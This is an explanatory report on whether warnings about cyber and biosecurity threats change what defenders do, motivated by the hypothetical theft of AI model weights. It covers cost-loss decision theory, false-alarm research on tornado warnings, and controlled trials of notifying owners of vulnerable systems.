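# Whether threat warnings change what cyber and biosecurity defenders do

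## What a threat warning is and how its effect is measured

A threat warning is any message sent to a defender about a threat so that the defender can act on it. Governments, companies and researchers often send them about software flaws, criminal groups and disease outbreaks. If someone stole a dangerous AI model, and its developer or a government warned the people who could block its misuse, would those people do anything differently?

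No one has tested a notice of that kind, so we can only infer its effect from warnings about other things. Most of the measured evidence comes from cybersecurity, and much less comes from biosecurity, the protection of people against dangerous pathogens and toxins.

### Stolen model weights

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The research organisation RAND, in a report on protecting weights, describes them as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Weights are stored as computer files, so anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model without its developer.

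That is why a theft cannot be undone. The thief can make more copies, and the developer cannot recall them. Controls that run on the developer's own servers don't apply to these copies, so the developer cannot close the thief's account, filter the thief's questions or withdraw the model if it proves more dangerous than it seemed. The thief can also retrain the model to weaken any refusals it learned in training.

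A stolen access key can be deactivated, but stolen model weights, like other data, cannot be retrieved once copied. In autumn 2026, Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other firms, exposed a key that the coding-software maker Cursor had issued to it. Cursor deactivated the key, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, but could not retrieve the data that an attacker had already copied with it.

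News searches up to 2 December 2026 found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. (RAND uses "frontier model" to mean one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development.) The lack of confirmed reports is weak evidence that no theft has happened, since a developer might not notice a theft or might keep quiet about it.

The nearest confirmed case is Fireworks, which disclosed two breaches in October 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company said the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, and the Russian business outlet Инк both list model weights among the affected data. But Fireworks is a host with more than 10,000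 customers, not a frontier developer. It gives developers access to open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the loss appears to have been customers' own data and unfinished models.

Two other break-ins reached internal systems at AI companies, with no known loss of frontier weights. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for the public, described an intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruder reached internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. The commentator thezvi reported in *AI #192* that red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, had got into the frontier developer Anthropic's workspace on Slack, a messaging service, which is far short of access to weights.

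Theft of weights also differs from distillation, in which someone trains a second model to imitate the first by using its outputs, without taking any files from the developer. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based companies had used distillation on a large scale to extract capabilities from American models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the second model can acquire advanced capabilities without the original's safeguards, so distillation poses some of the same danger to outsiders as theft.

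A stolen-model notice is a message telling outside defenders that someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous AI model. Defenders can't work out what to fix from news of a theft alone, so it is an open question what information would make the notice useful.

### Who the defenders are

A defender is anyone who can block or limit an attack. A stolen AI model could concern two very different groups of defenders, those in cybersecurity and those in biosecurity. OpenAI points out that a model that can help defenders find software flaws can also help attackers exploit them, and that a model useful in biological research could help someone develop a harmful pathogen.

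In cybersecurity the largest group is system owners, meaning anyone who runs computers, such as hospitals, water companies and shops. Their main response is remediation, which means removing a weakness by patching (installing a corrected version of the software), changing a setting or disconnecting the system. They can't patch until the software maker has written the patch. Security teams monitor networks for intruders. They want warnings to provide threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods, shared so that others can detect or block them. The most usable part is often an indicator, a technical trace such as an internet address or a file fingerprint that a security system can search for.

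On the biological side, companies that make DNA to order for laboratories can change their synthesis screening, the checks on what a customer orders and who the customer is. For instance, they can ask more questions before they ship. Clinicians can test a patient for a disease they would not otherwise have considered. Laboratories can run additional tests or send an unusual sample to a specialist centre. These steps raise the chance of detecting a threat but, unlike a patch, don't remove a weakness. Their benefit is harder to observe because there is usually no threat to detect.

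### Specific and general, voluntary and binding

A specific warning names a flaw, system, order or patient and says what to do about it. For example, in a recall letter, a car maker names the model and the faulty part and asks the owner to book a repair. A general warning says that a threat has grown without naming a particular thing to fix, as when police tell a neighbourhood that burglaries are up.

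The Cursor incident led to a specific warning. The attacker had placed a tampered extension, an add-on for programmers, in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Network Security Magazine gave the date and the two affected version numbers, and said the extension had reached at most 5,000 recipients. It advised anyone who had installed either version to look for unexpected login keys and revoke exposed credentials. Readers could check in minutes whether the warning applied to them.

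Warnings about attack tools are harder to classify as general or specific. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an AI-driven attack framework. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) mentions the warning in its account of a breach at US intelligence agencies, in which ARTEX is believed to have played a part. A warning that such a tool exists is general, but it becomes more specific if the sender adds indicators or names the flaws the tool exploits. A notice that a model has been stolen would be as hard to classify, and perhaps harder, because a model can assist with many kinds of attack.

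Warnings can also be voluntary or binding. A patient may ignore a dentist's suggestion to floss, but a fire inspector who orders a blocked exit cleared by Friday can close the building. Binding orders tend to be specific, because an inspector can only check compliance with a definite requirement.

A warning can be mandatory for some readers and optional for others. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a public list, called the KEV catalog, of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Federal civilian agencies must fix the listed flaws by a deadline, while private companies can choose whether to use the list. So when agencies fix a listed flaw quickly, they are responding partly to the deadline and only partly to the information.

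### From sending to reduced harm

A warning reduces harm only if seven things happen. Someone has to send it, and it has to be delivered. The right person must read it, believe it, be able to act on it, and act. The action then has to reduce the harm.

*Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (Maass, Pridöhl and colleagues, 2021), a guide for researchers who contact the owners of vulnerable systems, describes problems at most of these points. Senders often have to take addresses from registries of domain owners or guess at standard mailboxes. The recipient may be an internet provider or a national response team, which then has to pass the message on. Emails bounce, sometimes after days of retries and sometimes without any notice to the sender. Spam filters catch bulk messages that resemble one another. An automatic reply may mean that nobody has read the message.

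Recipients then have to decide whether the message is genuine. Some take it for spam, a scam or a legal threat, and a few threaten legal action in reply. Others look up the sender and call.

A reader who believes the warning may still be unable to act on it, because no patch exists yet or because the vulnerable machine runs something a hospital cannot switch off. Others may have little motive to act. Maass and colleagues note that the party responsible for a system is not always the one harmed by its weakness. For example, attackers can use a badly configured server to flood somebody else with traffic, and its owner may hardly notice.

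Modest losses at each step add up to a large total loss. Suppose that 10,000 owners run a vulnerable system and that four in five get through each step.

| Step | What has to happen | Owners left out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The sender finds an address and writes to it | 8,000 |
| Delivered | The message reaches the mailbox | 6,400 |
| Read | The responsible person reads it | 5,120 |
| Believed | That person accepts it as genuine and relevant | 4,096 |
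| Possible to act on | A fix exists and the owner can apply it | 3,277 |
| Acted on | The owner applies the fix | 2,621 |
| Harm reduced | The fix comes in time and closes the attacker's route | 2,097 |

The final share is the product of the shares at the seven steps. At four in five per step, it is about 21%. At nine in ten it would be 48%, and at seven in ten only 8%. If an internet provider must also read the message and pass it on, those two extra steps, at four in five each, lower the 21% to 13%. The final share cannot exceed the share at any single step, so where only a tenth of owners can act at all, better wording will not raise the result above a tenth.

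Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to warnings as their number, or the share that are false, rises. Because of it, each warning can make people less likely to read and believe the next. This is one reason a warning's value depends on its drawbacks as well as the fixes it leads to.

A case from November 2026 shows how the last step can fail after the others have succeeded. Fireworks told the software company Notion about its breach on 2 November. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there. The warning was close to ideal because it came from a known sender, concerned one named system and called for an obvious response. Yet the intrusions dated from October, so disconnecting could prevent further exposure but not recover anything already taken.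 On 6 November, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might have accessed customer data.

In the other case, an attacker installed malware on some devices made by GL.iNet, which makes travel routers. The company advised customers to look for a particular running process, and later released new firmware that it said would remove the malware. Hackaday relays users' warnings that looking for that process might miss other backdoors. A consultancy that manages such devices found that upgrading the firmware while keeping the settings left a device's password file and login keys in place, so an owner could follow the company's advice and still have an intruder.

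### Measuring the effect

The simplest measure is the remediation rate, which is the share of warned parties that fix the problem by a stated date, or the share of known weaknesses fixed by then. The two can differ widely. Suppose 1,000 websites are vulnerable, and one hosting company runs half of them while 500 separate owners run one each. If only the hosting company fixes its sites, the rate is 50% of weaknesses but 0.2% of warned parties. Maass and colleagues therefore advise researchers to group systems by operator where they can.

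Median time to fix is the time by which half of the systems have been repaired. It can mislead when most systems stay broken and only the repaired ones are counted. If owners repair 200 of 1,000 systems within two months, and 100 of those within ten days, the median among repaired systems is ten days. The median for all 1,000 is not yet known, because fewer than half have been repaired.

A warning's added effect is the remediation rate of warned parties minus that of comparable unwarned ones. The comparison is needed because flaws also get removed for other reasons, such as automatic updates, press coverage or the scrapping of old machines. Suppose 400 of 1,000 warned owners fix a flaw within a month, a raw rate of 40%, and 350 of 1,000 comparable unwarned owners also fix it. The warning then accounts for only about 50 of the 400 fixes, an added effect of five percentage points. Reporting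 the 40% as the warning's effect would overstate it eightfold. With groups of this size, chance variation makes an added effect of anywhere from about one to nine points plausible.

Relative figures can mislead in the other direction. A warning that raises the fix rate from 1% to 2% doubles it but adds only one percentage point, so the sender needs 100 warnings for each additional fix. A rise from 40% to 50% is only a 25% relative increase, but it adds ten points, or one additional fix for every ten warnings. Percentage points are more useful to a defender deciding where to focus effort.

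The more alike the groups are, the more reliable the comparison. Maass and colleagues recommend first scanning for vulnerable systems, then dividing their owners into warned groups and an unwarned control group, balanced by factors such as country and industry. Scanning should start at least one to two weeks before the first notice, to check that the groups behave alike. Researchers should scan again just before sending the notices, to avoid warning owners who have already fixed the problem, and then keep scanning, ideally several times a day, to count the fixes. Repeated scans are more reliable than asking recipients, because some report repairs they have not made. At the end, researchers should tell the control group about the flaw too.

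News of a warning can reach unwarned owners through social media or a shared service provider. If they act on it, the measured added effect will be smaller than the true one.

The same subtraction applies to clinicians and DNA suppliers, with outcomes such as the share of patients tested or the share of suspicious orders refused. But researchers cannot scan a clinic from outside, so they have to rely on its records or its cooperation.

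When a warning goes to everyone at once, researchers have no unwarned group to compare against. The same would be true of a public announcement that a model had been stolen. Researchers then have to compare behaviour before and after the warning, or compare flaws on an official list with flaws that are not on it. Both methods give weaker evidence than a comparison with an unwarned group. An agency lists a flaw because attackers are using it, and many owners would have had that reason to fix it even without the list.

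## The theory of when a warning is worth sending

A warning can lead to 50 extra fixes among 1,000 warned owners and still not be worthwhile, because every fix takes its owner time or money and attackers would never have touched many of the fixed systems. Weather forecasters have long faced the same problem. A fruit grower wastes fuel by lighting heaters on every cold night, but will eventually lose a crop by never lighting them.

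### The cost-loss rule

Forecasters weigh these two errors against each other with the cost-loss model. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to Ångström in 1922, and Murphy used it in the 1960s to analyse what forecasts are worth to their users. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The boy who cried wolf*, explain it with the fable's villagers. Villagers who run up the hill give up work worth C, whether or not they find a wolf. Villagers who stay at home lose nothing if there is no wolf, but lose the flock, worth L, if there is a wolf.

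The villagers' protection is complete, because running up the hill saves every sheep. Defenders rarely have anything so reliable, so the rule needs a term r for the fraction of the loss that protection removes. Let p be the probability of an attack during some period. A defender who does nothing expects to lose p × L. One who protects pays C and still expects to lose p × (1 − r) × L. Protecting is cheaper on average when

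C + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × r × L > C.

Dividing both sides by rL gives a threshold of C/(rL), and the defender should protect when p exceeds it. In the simplest case, which Palmer and Richardson give in *Decisions, decisions…!*, precautions cost a tenth of the loss and prevent all of it, so a user should take them whenever the forecast probability is above 10%.

Suppose a hypothetical company could rebuild a weak system for $50,000, and that doing so would halve the $2 million loss from an attack. Rebuilding would save $1 million if the attack came, so the threshold is a probability of attack of $50,000 divided by $1 million, or 5%.

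If a warning raises the company's estimate of p from 1% to 3%, the company still shouldn't rebuild, because it would spend $50,000 to avoid an expected loss of $30,000. If the warning raises p from 1% to 8%, rebuilding avoids an expected loss of $80,000, and the company gains $30,000 on average. The same news is worth nothing to a company that already put the risk at 6%, because it should have rebuilt before the warning came. Good news can also have value, since a company that learns its risk is 2% and not 7% can cancel the rebuild and come out $30,000 ahead on average.

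A specific warning can also lower the threshold. Part of the $50,000 may be the cost of finding out which system is weak. If the warning names the flaw and the setting to change, C might fall to $5,000. The threshold would then be 0.5%, and the company should act even at its original 1% risk. A general warning doesn't reduce C, so it has to raise p above the original threshold.

A warning is more useful if the sender states a probability. If a warning puts the risk at 8%, a company whose threshold for acting is 5% should act, and a hospital whose threshold is 20% should not. If the warning says only that "the threat is elevated", neither can tell whether the risk is above its threshold.

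### What the information is worth

The $30,000 gain applies only to periods with a warning, so someone deciding whether to fund a warning service has to average it over the quiet periods too. If 1% is a sound estimate of the company's average risk, the risk can jump to 8% in at most one period in eight, or the average would be higher than 1%. If a warning arrives in one period out of ten, the service is worth $3,000 per period to a company that responds.

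Perfect warnings, which come before every attack and at no other time, would be worth more. The company would spend $50,000 in the 1% of periods that bring an attack and save $1 million each time, an average gain of $9,500 per period. That is the most that any warnings could be worth to the company, and the amount depends heavily on the risk it started with.

| Average risk of attack | Best choice without warnings | Value of perfect warnings, per period |
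|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Do nothing | $950 |
| 1% | Do nothing | $9,500 |
| 5% | Either | $47,500 |
| 20% | Protect | $40,000 |
| 50% | Protect | $25,000 |

A warning is most valuable at the threshold, where the company is least sure what to do. Similarly, according to CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, forecasts have the greatest relative value for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the usual frequency of the event. Warnings are most useful to defenders who fall between a bank that attackers probe every day, which will have protected itself already, and a small shop that nobody attacks, which has little to gain.

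### From one defender to ten thousand

Suppose a sender warns 10,000 such companies and the added effect is eight percentage points, which matches the 8% risk only by coincidence. The warning then causes 800 companies to protect themselves, and at $30,000 each the gain is $24 million.

Counting attacks gives the same total. Of the 800 companies, 64 would be attacked, and protection saves each of them $1 million, or $64 million in all. The 800 rebuilds cost $50,000 each, or $40 million. The 736 companies that would not have been attacked gain nothing from rebuilding, but they could not have known that beforehand.

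If the sender spends $500,000 confirming the threat and writing and delivering the warning, the gain falls to $23.5 million. Recipients also have costs, even if they take no protective action. If each of the 10,000 companies spends an hour of staff time at $100, the gain falls by another $1 million, to $22.5 million. With combined costs of $1.5 million, the warning breaks even if it leads 50 more companies to act, which raises the share that act by half a percentage point.

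A cheap warning about a large loss can therefore be worth sending even if it produces a very small response. The cost-loss rule alone predicts a much larger response. All 10,000 companies have the same figures, so all of them should act, for a gain of $300 million. If the warning raises the share that act by eight percentage points, it delivers 8% of that gain. The size of this added effect in practice has to be measured in controlled trials, because it cannot be calculated from the theory.

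### False alarms

A company that follows the rule will act on many false alarms. At a risk of 8%, 23 of every 25 companies that protect themselves will not be attacked, and at the 5% threshold, 19 of every 20 will not be. Roulston and Smith suggest that the shepherd boy's mistake may have been to overestimate the villagers' rationality. If wolves do enough damage, villagers should keep running up the hill even after several wasted trips.

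The false-alarm effect is the part of alert fatigue that comes from warnings that prove false. If it is real, each warning risks reducing the response to later ones, a loss that the $22.5 million leaves out. Suppose that a sender could issue ten warnings a year that raise p to 6%, each worth $10,000 to a company that acts, and two that raise it to 15%, each worth $100,000. If the sender issues all twelve, 40% of companies respond to each, and the average recipient gains $120,000. If it issues only the two serious ones, 70% respond, and the average gain is $140,000, so the sender does better to withhold the other ten even though each is worth acting on. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* presents a newer framework for valuing forecasts that includes a penalty for such declining trust.

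The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, after allowing for tornado strength and the length of notice. But casualties are an indirect measure of whether people took shelter, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways.

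In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 people in counties that had received tornado warnings, asking within a month of each event what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take shelter, look for more information or protect their property. The correlation between the ratio and sheltering was weak, at about −0.2, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution in interpreting it.

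The study also found that most respondents had not noticed how often alarms were false, which makes the result harder to explain. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official ratio was above 50% in most areas. The villagers in the fable, by contrast, stop coming because they have noticed that the boy keeps being wrong.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a later survey of about 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States, found that the actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, while county records put the figure at about 87%. Those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report acting, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. However, the study relied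 on self-reported behaviour, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every recorded warning had been false, which would have made an effect harder to detect.

Trainor and colleagues report that most earlier research on hurricanes and floods also found no false-alarm effect. Together, the studies make some effect plausible for tornadoes but don't establish its size. The effect could be larger in cybersecurity. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, while a company that has spent $50,000 on a false alarm has reason to remember it, and a security team may receive more warnings in a day than a household does in years. The tornado studies did not test this inference, however.

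Reducing false alarms can also mean missing more real events. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that between 2011 and 2015 the false-alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about fell from 75% to 58%. For every 100 tornadoes, that is roughly 67 fewer false alarms and 17 more tornadoes without a warning, or about four false alarms avoided for each extra miss. Under the cost-loss rule, this trade-off benefits only users with a threshold above 20%. The company with its 5% threshold would be worse off, unless the cut in false alarms also made people considerably more responsive.

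Repeating a warning can have less effect even when the danger is real. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues, 2025) used data from 580,000 phones to track people's movements during the February 2024 wildfires in Valparaíso, Chile. Phone connectivity dropped by 80% within 90 minutes of the first alerts, a sign that people were leaving. Later messages had less effect, but those readiest to leave had already gone, so this doesn't necessarily mean that people had tired of the warnings. Many people also left areas that had received no alert, which would shrink any measured added effect.

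### Free riding

So far the sender has wanted defenders to be safe and has been willing to give something up for it. But much of what senders know comes from companies that have been attacked, and those companies may prefer to keep quiet. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists some of their reasons. They worry about breaking privacy or antitrust law and about hurting their sales and share price. Competitors can also free ride, using the information without sharing any in return.

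*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) presents a mathematical model of two firms. Each firm chooses its security spending to minimise the sum of that spending and its expected loss from a breach. If one firm shares what it has learned, part of its spending also protects the other.

In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared information protects the recipient as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose that each firm would spend $100,000 alone, and that each shares half of what it learns. Each then cuts its own spending to about $66,700 and gets the equivalent of $33,300 from the other. Both are as secure as before and spend a third less. In other versions, security can rise, or it can fall slightly if a firm cuts its spending by more than the shared information makes up for. The firm's total expected cost goes down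 in every case.

A firm that receives good warnings may reasonably spend less on its own monitoring. The warnings then save the firm money but may not make it harder to attack. Judging them only by their effect on security would miss the benefit of those savings.

In the model, each firm also ignores the benefit of its spending to the other, so their combined position would improve if either spent a little more. If the firms can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. When one firm reveals more, the other spends less and so has less to share in return. Gordon and colleagues show that a sharing organisation could in principle correct this by charging each member for the other members' losses and paying it a fixed subsidy, but the organisation would need to know every member's risks and potential losses.

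Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by adding customers to the model. If customers trust firms that invest in security and cooperate on it, sharing brings in sales. When one firm shares or invests more, its rival then does more of both, provided that the first firm's investment does not draw away too many of the rival's customers. The gains are greater for larger firms and in more competitive industries. Sharing also carries a risk that news of a firm's breaches will leak, so firms never share everything, and they share nothing if sharing puts customers off.

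The two models reach different conclusions because Gal-Or and Ghose assume that customers reward security, while Gordon and colleagues leave customers out. Gal-Or and Ghose's assumption suits companies that sell security products, whose customers pay attention to security. It is less convincing for a hospital or a water company, whose customers can rarely judge its security or go elsewhere. Gordon and colleagues had limited evidence at the time, but it fitted their pessimism. In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified one of the industry centres for sharing such information.

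An AI developer whose model weights were stolen would be in a similar position. Announcing the theft would expose it to embarrassment and legal risk, while most of the benefit would go to other people.

### Defenders who do not fit the model

Richardson notes that the basic cost-loss model applies only when users can express consequences as numbers and care only about their average expense over the long run. If a $2 million loss would bankrupt a small firm, the firm has good reason to protect itself even when the risk is well below 5%, so the rule predicts too little response from such firms.

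Defenders may also misjudge p. Lim and colleagues describe several biases that researchers have found in how people judge rare dangers. Some people believe they are safer than other people. Some focus on the small near-term risk and overlook how it accumulates, although a 1% risk each month is about 11% over a year. A company that reads a warning of an 8% risk but still believes its own risk is 3% will do nothing and forgo the $30,000, so the rule overstates its response.

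People also overrate dangers they can easily picture. If the true risk is 3% and vivid news persuades a company that it is 8%, the company spends $50,000 to avoid an expected loss of $30,000. Researchers studying the warning would count this response as a success, although it wastes $20,000. The rule can also undervalue warnings when companies misjudge their risk. A company that faces an 8% risk but has always assumed 1% already needs protection, so a reminder with no new information is worth $30,000 if it gets the company to act.

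Other defenders understand the risk but cannot do much about it. If no patch exists, r may be close to zero, and no probability is high enough to justify the cost. Delay also lowers r. If a company takes so long to rebuild that it prevents only a fifth of the expected loss, its threshold rises from 5% to 12.5%, and the 8% warning is no longer worth acting on. A hospital that must shut down a scanner to patch it might have a C of $200,000 and a threshold of 20%. A calculation that uses typical values of C and r for everyone will overstate both the number of defenders who act and the benefit of warning them.

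The last difficulty is that the loss may fall on someone else, as when attackers use a badly configured server to flood other people's systems. Suppose the company bears only a quarter of the $2 million loss. Its threshold rises to 20%, so it will ignore an 8% warning even though protection would save society $30,000 on average. DNA suppliers are an extreme case, because a supplier that refuses a suspicious order loses the sale, while the harm from a misused order would fall mostly on the public.

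When defenders do act, the same gap makes their actions worth more than the companies' own accounts suggest. If an attack costs the company $2 million and its customers another $3 million, and protection halves both losses, each of the 800 responses is worth $150,000 rather than $30,000. The total gain before the sender's costs is $120 million. Some of that gain may not be real, because an attacker who finds one company protected may move on to another. Apart from that effect, counting only the company's own loss understates the benefit, but it predicts how many companies will act better than counting everybody's losses, which predicts too many responses.

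## Controlled trials of notifying owners of vulnerable systems

The cost-loss rule shows whether a defender should act on a warning, but not how many defenders will. Researchers have measured this for software flaws by warning some owners of vulnerable systems, leaving comparable owners unwarned, and scanning both groups for repairs. In three of the largest trials, warnings raised the share of owners who fixed the flaw by between about two and about fifteen percentage points. In most trials, more than half of the warned owners still had not fixed the flaw when the researchers stopped scanning.

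### Heartbleed

In April 2014 the makers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts web and email traffic, announced a flaw known as Heartbleed. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could hold passwords and encryption keys. A patch came out the same day and the flaw made news worldwide, but patching levelled off after about two weeks with many servers still exposed. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues describe what happened when they wrote to the people responsible for those servers.

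The researchers looked up the address for abuse complaints that each network operator had registered. They excluded devices that owners probably couldn't patch, which left 4,648 contacts, and split these randomly into two halves. On 28 April, three weeks after the announcement, they emailed the first half. The email introduced the research, listed the recipient's vulnerable machines, explained the flaw and linked to a recovery guide. The second half served as the control group until 7 May, when it received the same email.

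After eight days, 39.5% of the warned contacts had patched at least one machine on their list, compared with 26.8% of those not yet warned. Durumeric and colleagues report this as a 47% increase, which is correct in relative terms, but the absolute increase is 12.7 percentage points, or one more contact patching for every eight emailed. With about 2,300 contacts in each group, chance could shift the absolute figure by about three points either way.

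Most of the gap opened on the first day, when 20.6% of warned contacts and 10.8% of unwarned ones had begun to patch. Over the following week the two groups patched at nearly the same pace, so most people who acted on the email did so right away.

The 12.7-point difference is a generous measure, because a contact responsible for hundreds of machines counted as soon as it had patched one. It also covers only the first eight days. The second half caught up after getting its email, and both halves levelled off near 57%. Everyone had been warned by then, so the trial cannot show how many of the extra repairs would have happened within a few weeks without a warning. Earlier repairs are still valuable when attackers are active, and Durumeric and colleagues recorded attempts to exploit the flaw within a day of the announcement.

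### Reports that nobody opened

Unlike Heartbleed, the flaws that Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues studied in *Hey, You Have a Problem* had not been in the news. The study covered 44,790 websites. Of these, 43,865 ran WordPress, a popular program for building websites, and had flaws that an update would remove. The other 925 were among the 10,000 most visited sites on the web. Each had a mistake in its own pages that allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a trusted site run hostile code in a visitor's browser. As far as the researchers knew, no one had told the owners of these 925 sites about the problem.

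The researchers divided the sites at random into five equal groups and left one of them unwarned. For the other four they used different channels:

- standard mailboxes at the site's own domain, such as webmaster@ or info@
- the address in WHOIS, the public register of domain owners
- the company hosting the site
- a national computer emergency response team (CERT) or a similar trusted body

The researchers asked the hosting companies and the response teams to pass the message on. Each message identified the flaw and linked to a technical report with advice on fixing it. The first notices went out on 14 January 2016, with reminders two and four weeks later, and the count ended on 16 February.

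Warned owners of WordPress sites fixed between 25.1% and 26.5% of them, depending on the notification channel, compared with 23.3% in the control group. The warnings raised the rate by about 2.5 percentage points, or 11%, which is one extra fix for every 40 reports. For site-specific flaws, the rate was between 8.6% and 16.8%, compared with 2.2% in the control group, an average gain of about ten points and an almost sixfold increase. Luck contributed to this second result because nine of the warned sites shared a faulty component from an outside supplier, and a single repair fixed all nine. No site in the control group used that component.

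The main obstacle was getting recipients to open the report. They opened 2,064 of the 35,832 reports sent, or 5.8%. Once someone had opened a report, the chance of a fix was about 40%. Multiplying the two rates gives 2.3%, which is close to the 2.7-percentage-point difference in fix rates between all warned sites and the control group. The match is partly coincidence, since some readers would have updated their sites anyway and some owners acted on the email without opening the report. The fix rate would not rise to 40% if everyone opened the report, because people who follow up on a stranger's email are probably more careful than those who don't.

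Messages failed at different points in different channels. Half of the WordPress sites had no working standard mailbox, so every email to them bounced. For 19%, the WHOIS data contained no email address. The response teams confirmed or acted on messages covering 7,567 of the 8,773 WordPress sites in their group, but somebody opened the report for only 601 of those sites. Ten of the 20 national teams reacted to the email without opening any reports. The five hosting companies with the most sites in the trial, 2,082 in total, also opened none.

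Hosting companies may have little reason to pass vulnerability notices on. *Behind the Curtain* (Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2025) examines how they handle these notices internally. It found that the companies regard flaws in a customer's website as the customer's problem, according to Help Net Security's *Why vulnerability reports stall inside shared hosting companies* (2025).

Other trials also favour contacting operators directly. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, notified thousands of parties about exposed industrial control systems, gaps in firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. They compared messages to registered network contacts, to national response teams, and to the American response team, and followed the systems for several weeks alongside a control group. Messages to the registered contacts worked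 best, but most contacts did nothing, and those who acted often fixed only some of their systems.

*Make notifications great again* (2017) reports a similar result for nameservers, the machines that direct traffic for a web address to the right computer. The researchers wrote either to the companies operating faulty nameservers or to those companies' customers. Writing to customers led to slightly fewer repairs than writing to operators, although operators might be expected to listen to complaints from customers they want to keep. Finding working addresses at scale was very difficult for both groups.

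### The same message about different flaws

In February 2017 the Saarland team ran another trial, with more than 24,000 sites, to find out where its messages were failing (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, *Didn't You Hear Me?*). The team wrote to each notified site's WHOIS address and standard mailboxes at the same time, using six versions of the message. It kept a control group, sent two reminders and counted fixes for six weeks.

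Some of the sites ran outdated WordPress, and others had left a Git folder open to the public. Programmers use Git to keep every past version of their code, so an exposed folder can reveal a site's source code and the passwords written into it. Owners warned about the Git folder fixed 20.4% to 25.8% of sites, compared with 13.0% in the control group. For WordPress, the range was 15.8% to 17.7%, compared with 14.2%, and only one of the six versions of the warning produced a statistically significant improvement over no warning.

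Delivery problems don't explain the difference, because emails to both kinds of site bounced at similar rates. One version of the email contained a small image that loaded from the researchers' server when someone opened the message, so they could also track whether it was opened.

| Step, among sites sent the version with the image | Exposed Git folder | Outdated WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| Sites warned | 1,548 | 2,370 |
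| Someone opened the email | 490 (32%) | 642 (27%) |
| Of those, someone also opened the report | 129 (26%) | 96 (15%) |
| Of those, the owner fixed the flaw | 96 (74%) | 32 (33%) |

The number of opened emails is a minimum, because some mail programs block images. But the two kinds of site differ little at that step and greatly at the last one. Stock and colleagues suggest that people who use Git tend to be programmers, while anybody can install WordPress. WordPress has also updated itself by default since late 2013, so a site still on an old version is more likely to be neglected. Consistent with this explanation, sites whose owners read the report and updated WordPress had last published something 60 days earlier on average, compared with 115 days for sites whose owners read it and did nothing.

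Some owners who did nothing may have chosen sensibly. A few told the researchers that an update might break other parts of their site, or that they were about to stop using WordPress. A 100% fix rate is therefore not the right target, as the cost-loss rule also implies.

The added effect of a warning also depends on what owners would have done without it. In the 2016 campaign, nearly a quarter of the unwarned WordPress sites were no longer counted as vulnerable within a month, mostly because of routine updates. Owners of sites with site-specific flaws could hardly have fixed them without a warning, because they did not know the flaws existed.

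*I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (Hennig, Veit and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2019 trial by Zeng and colleagues that warned system owners about errors in HTTPS, the system that encrypts web traffic. Depending on the error, 7% to 34% of warned owners fixed it. The trial also covered certificates from the firm Symantec, which were about to lose their trusted status. Within 40 days, 90% of owners had replaced these certificates, but the notices made no detectable difference.

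The table gives the results for which both rates are available. Ranges cover the different channels or versions of the message.

| Trial | Flaw | Time allowed | Fixed, warned | Fixed, unwarned | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durumeric and colleagues | Heartbleed (at least one machine patched) | 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% | 13 |
| Stock and colleagues, 2016 campaign | Outdated WordPress | 1 month | 25.1–26.5% | 23.3% | 2 to 3 |
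| Stock and colleagues, 2016 campaign | Site-specific flaws | 1 month | 8.6–16.8% | 2.2% | 6 to 15 |
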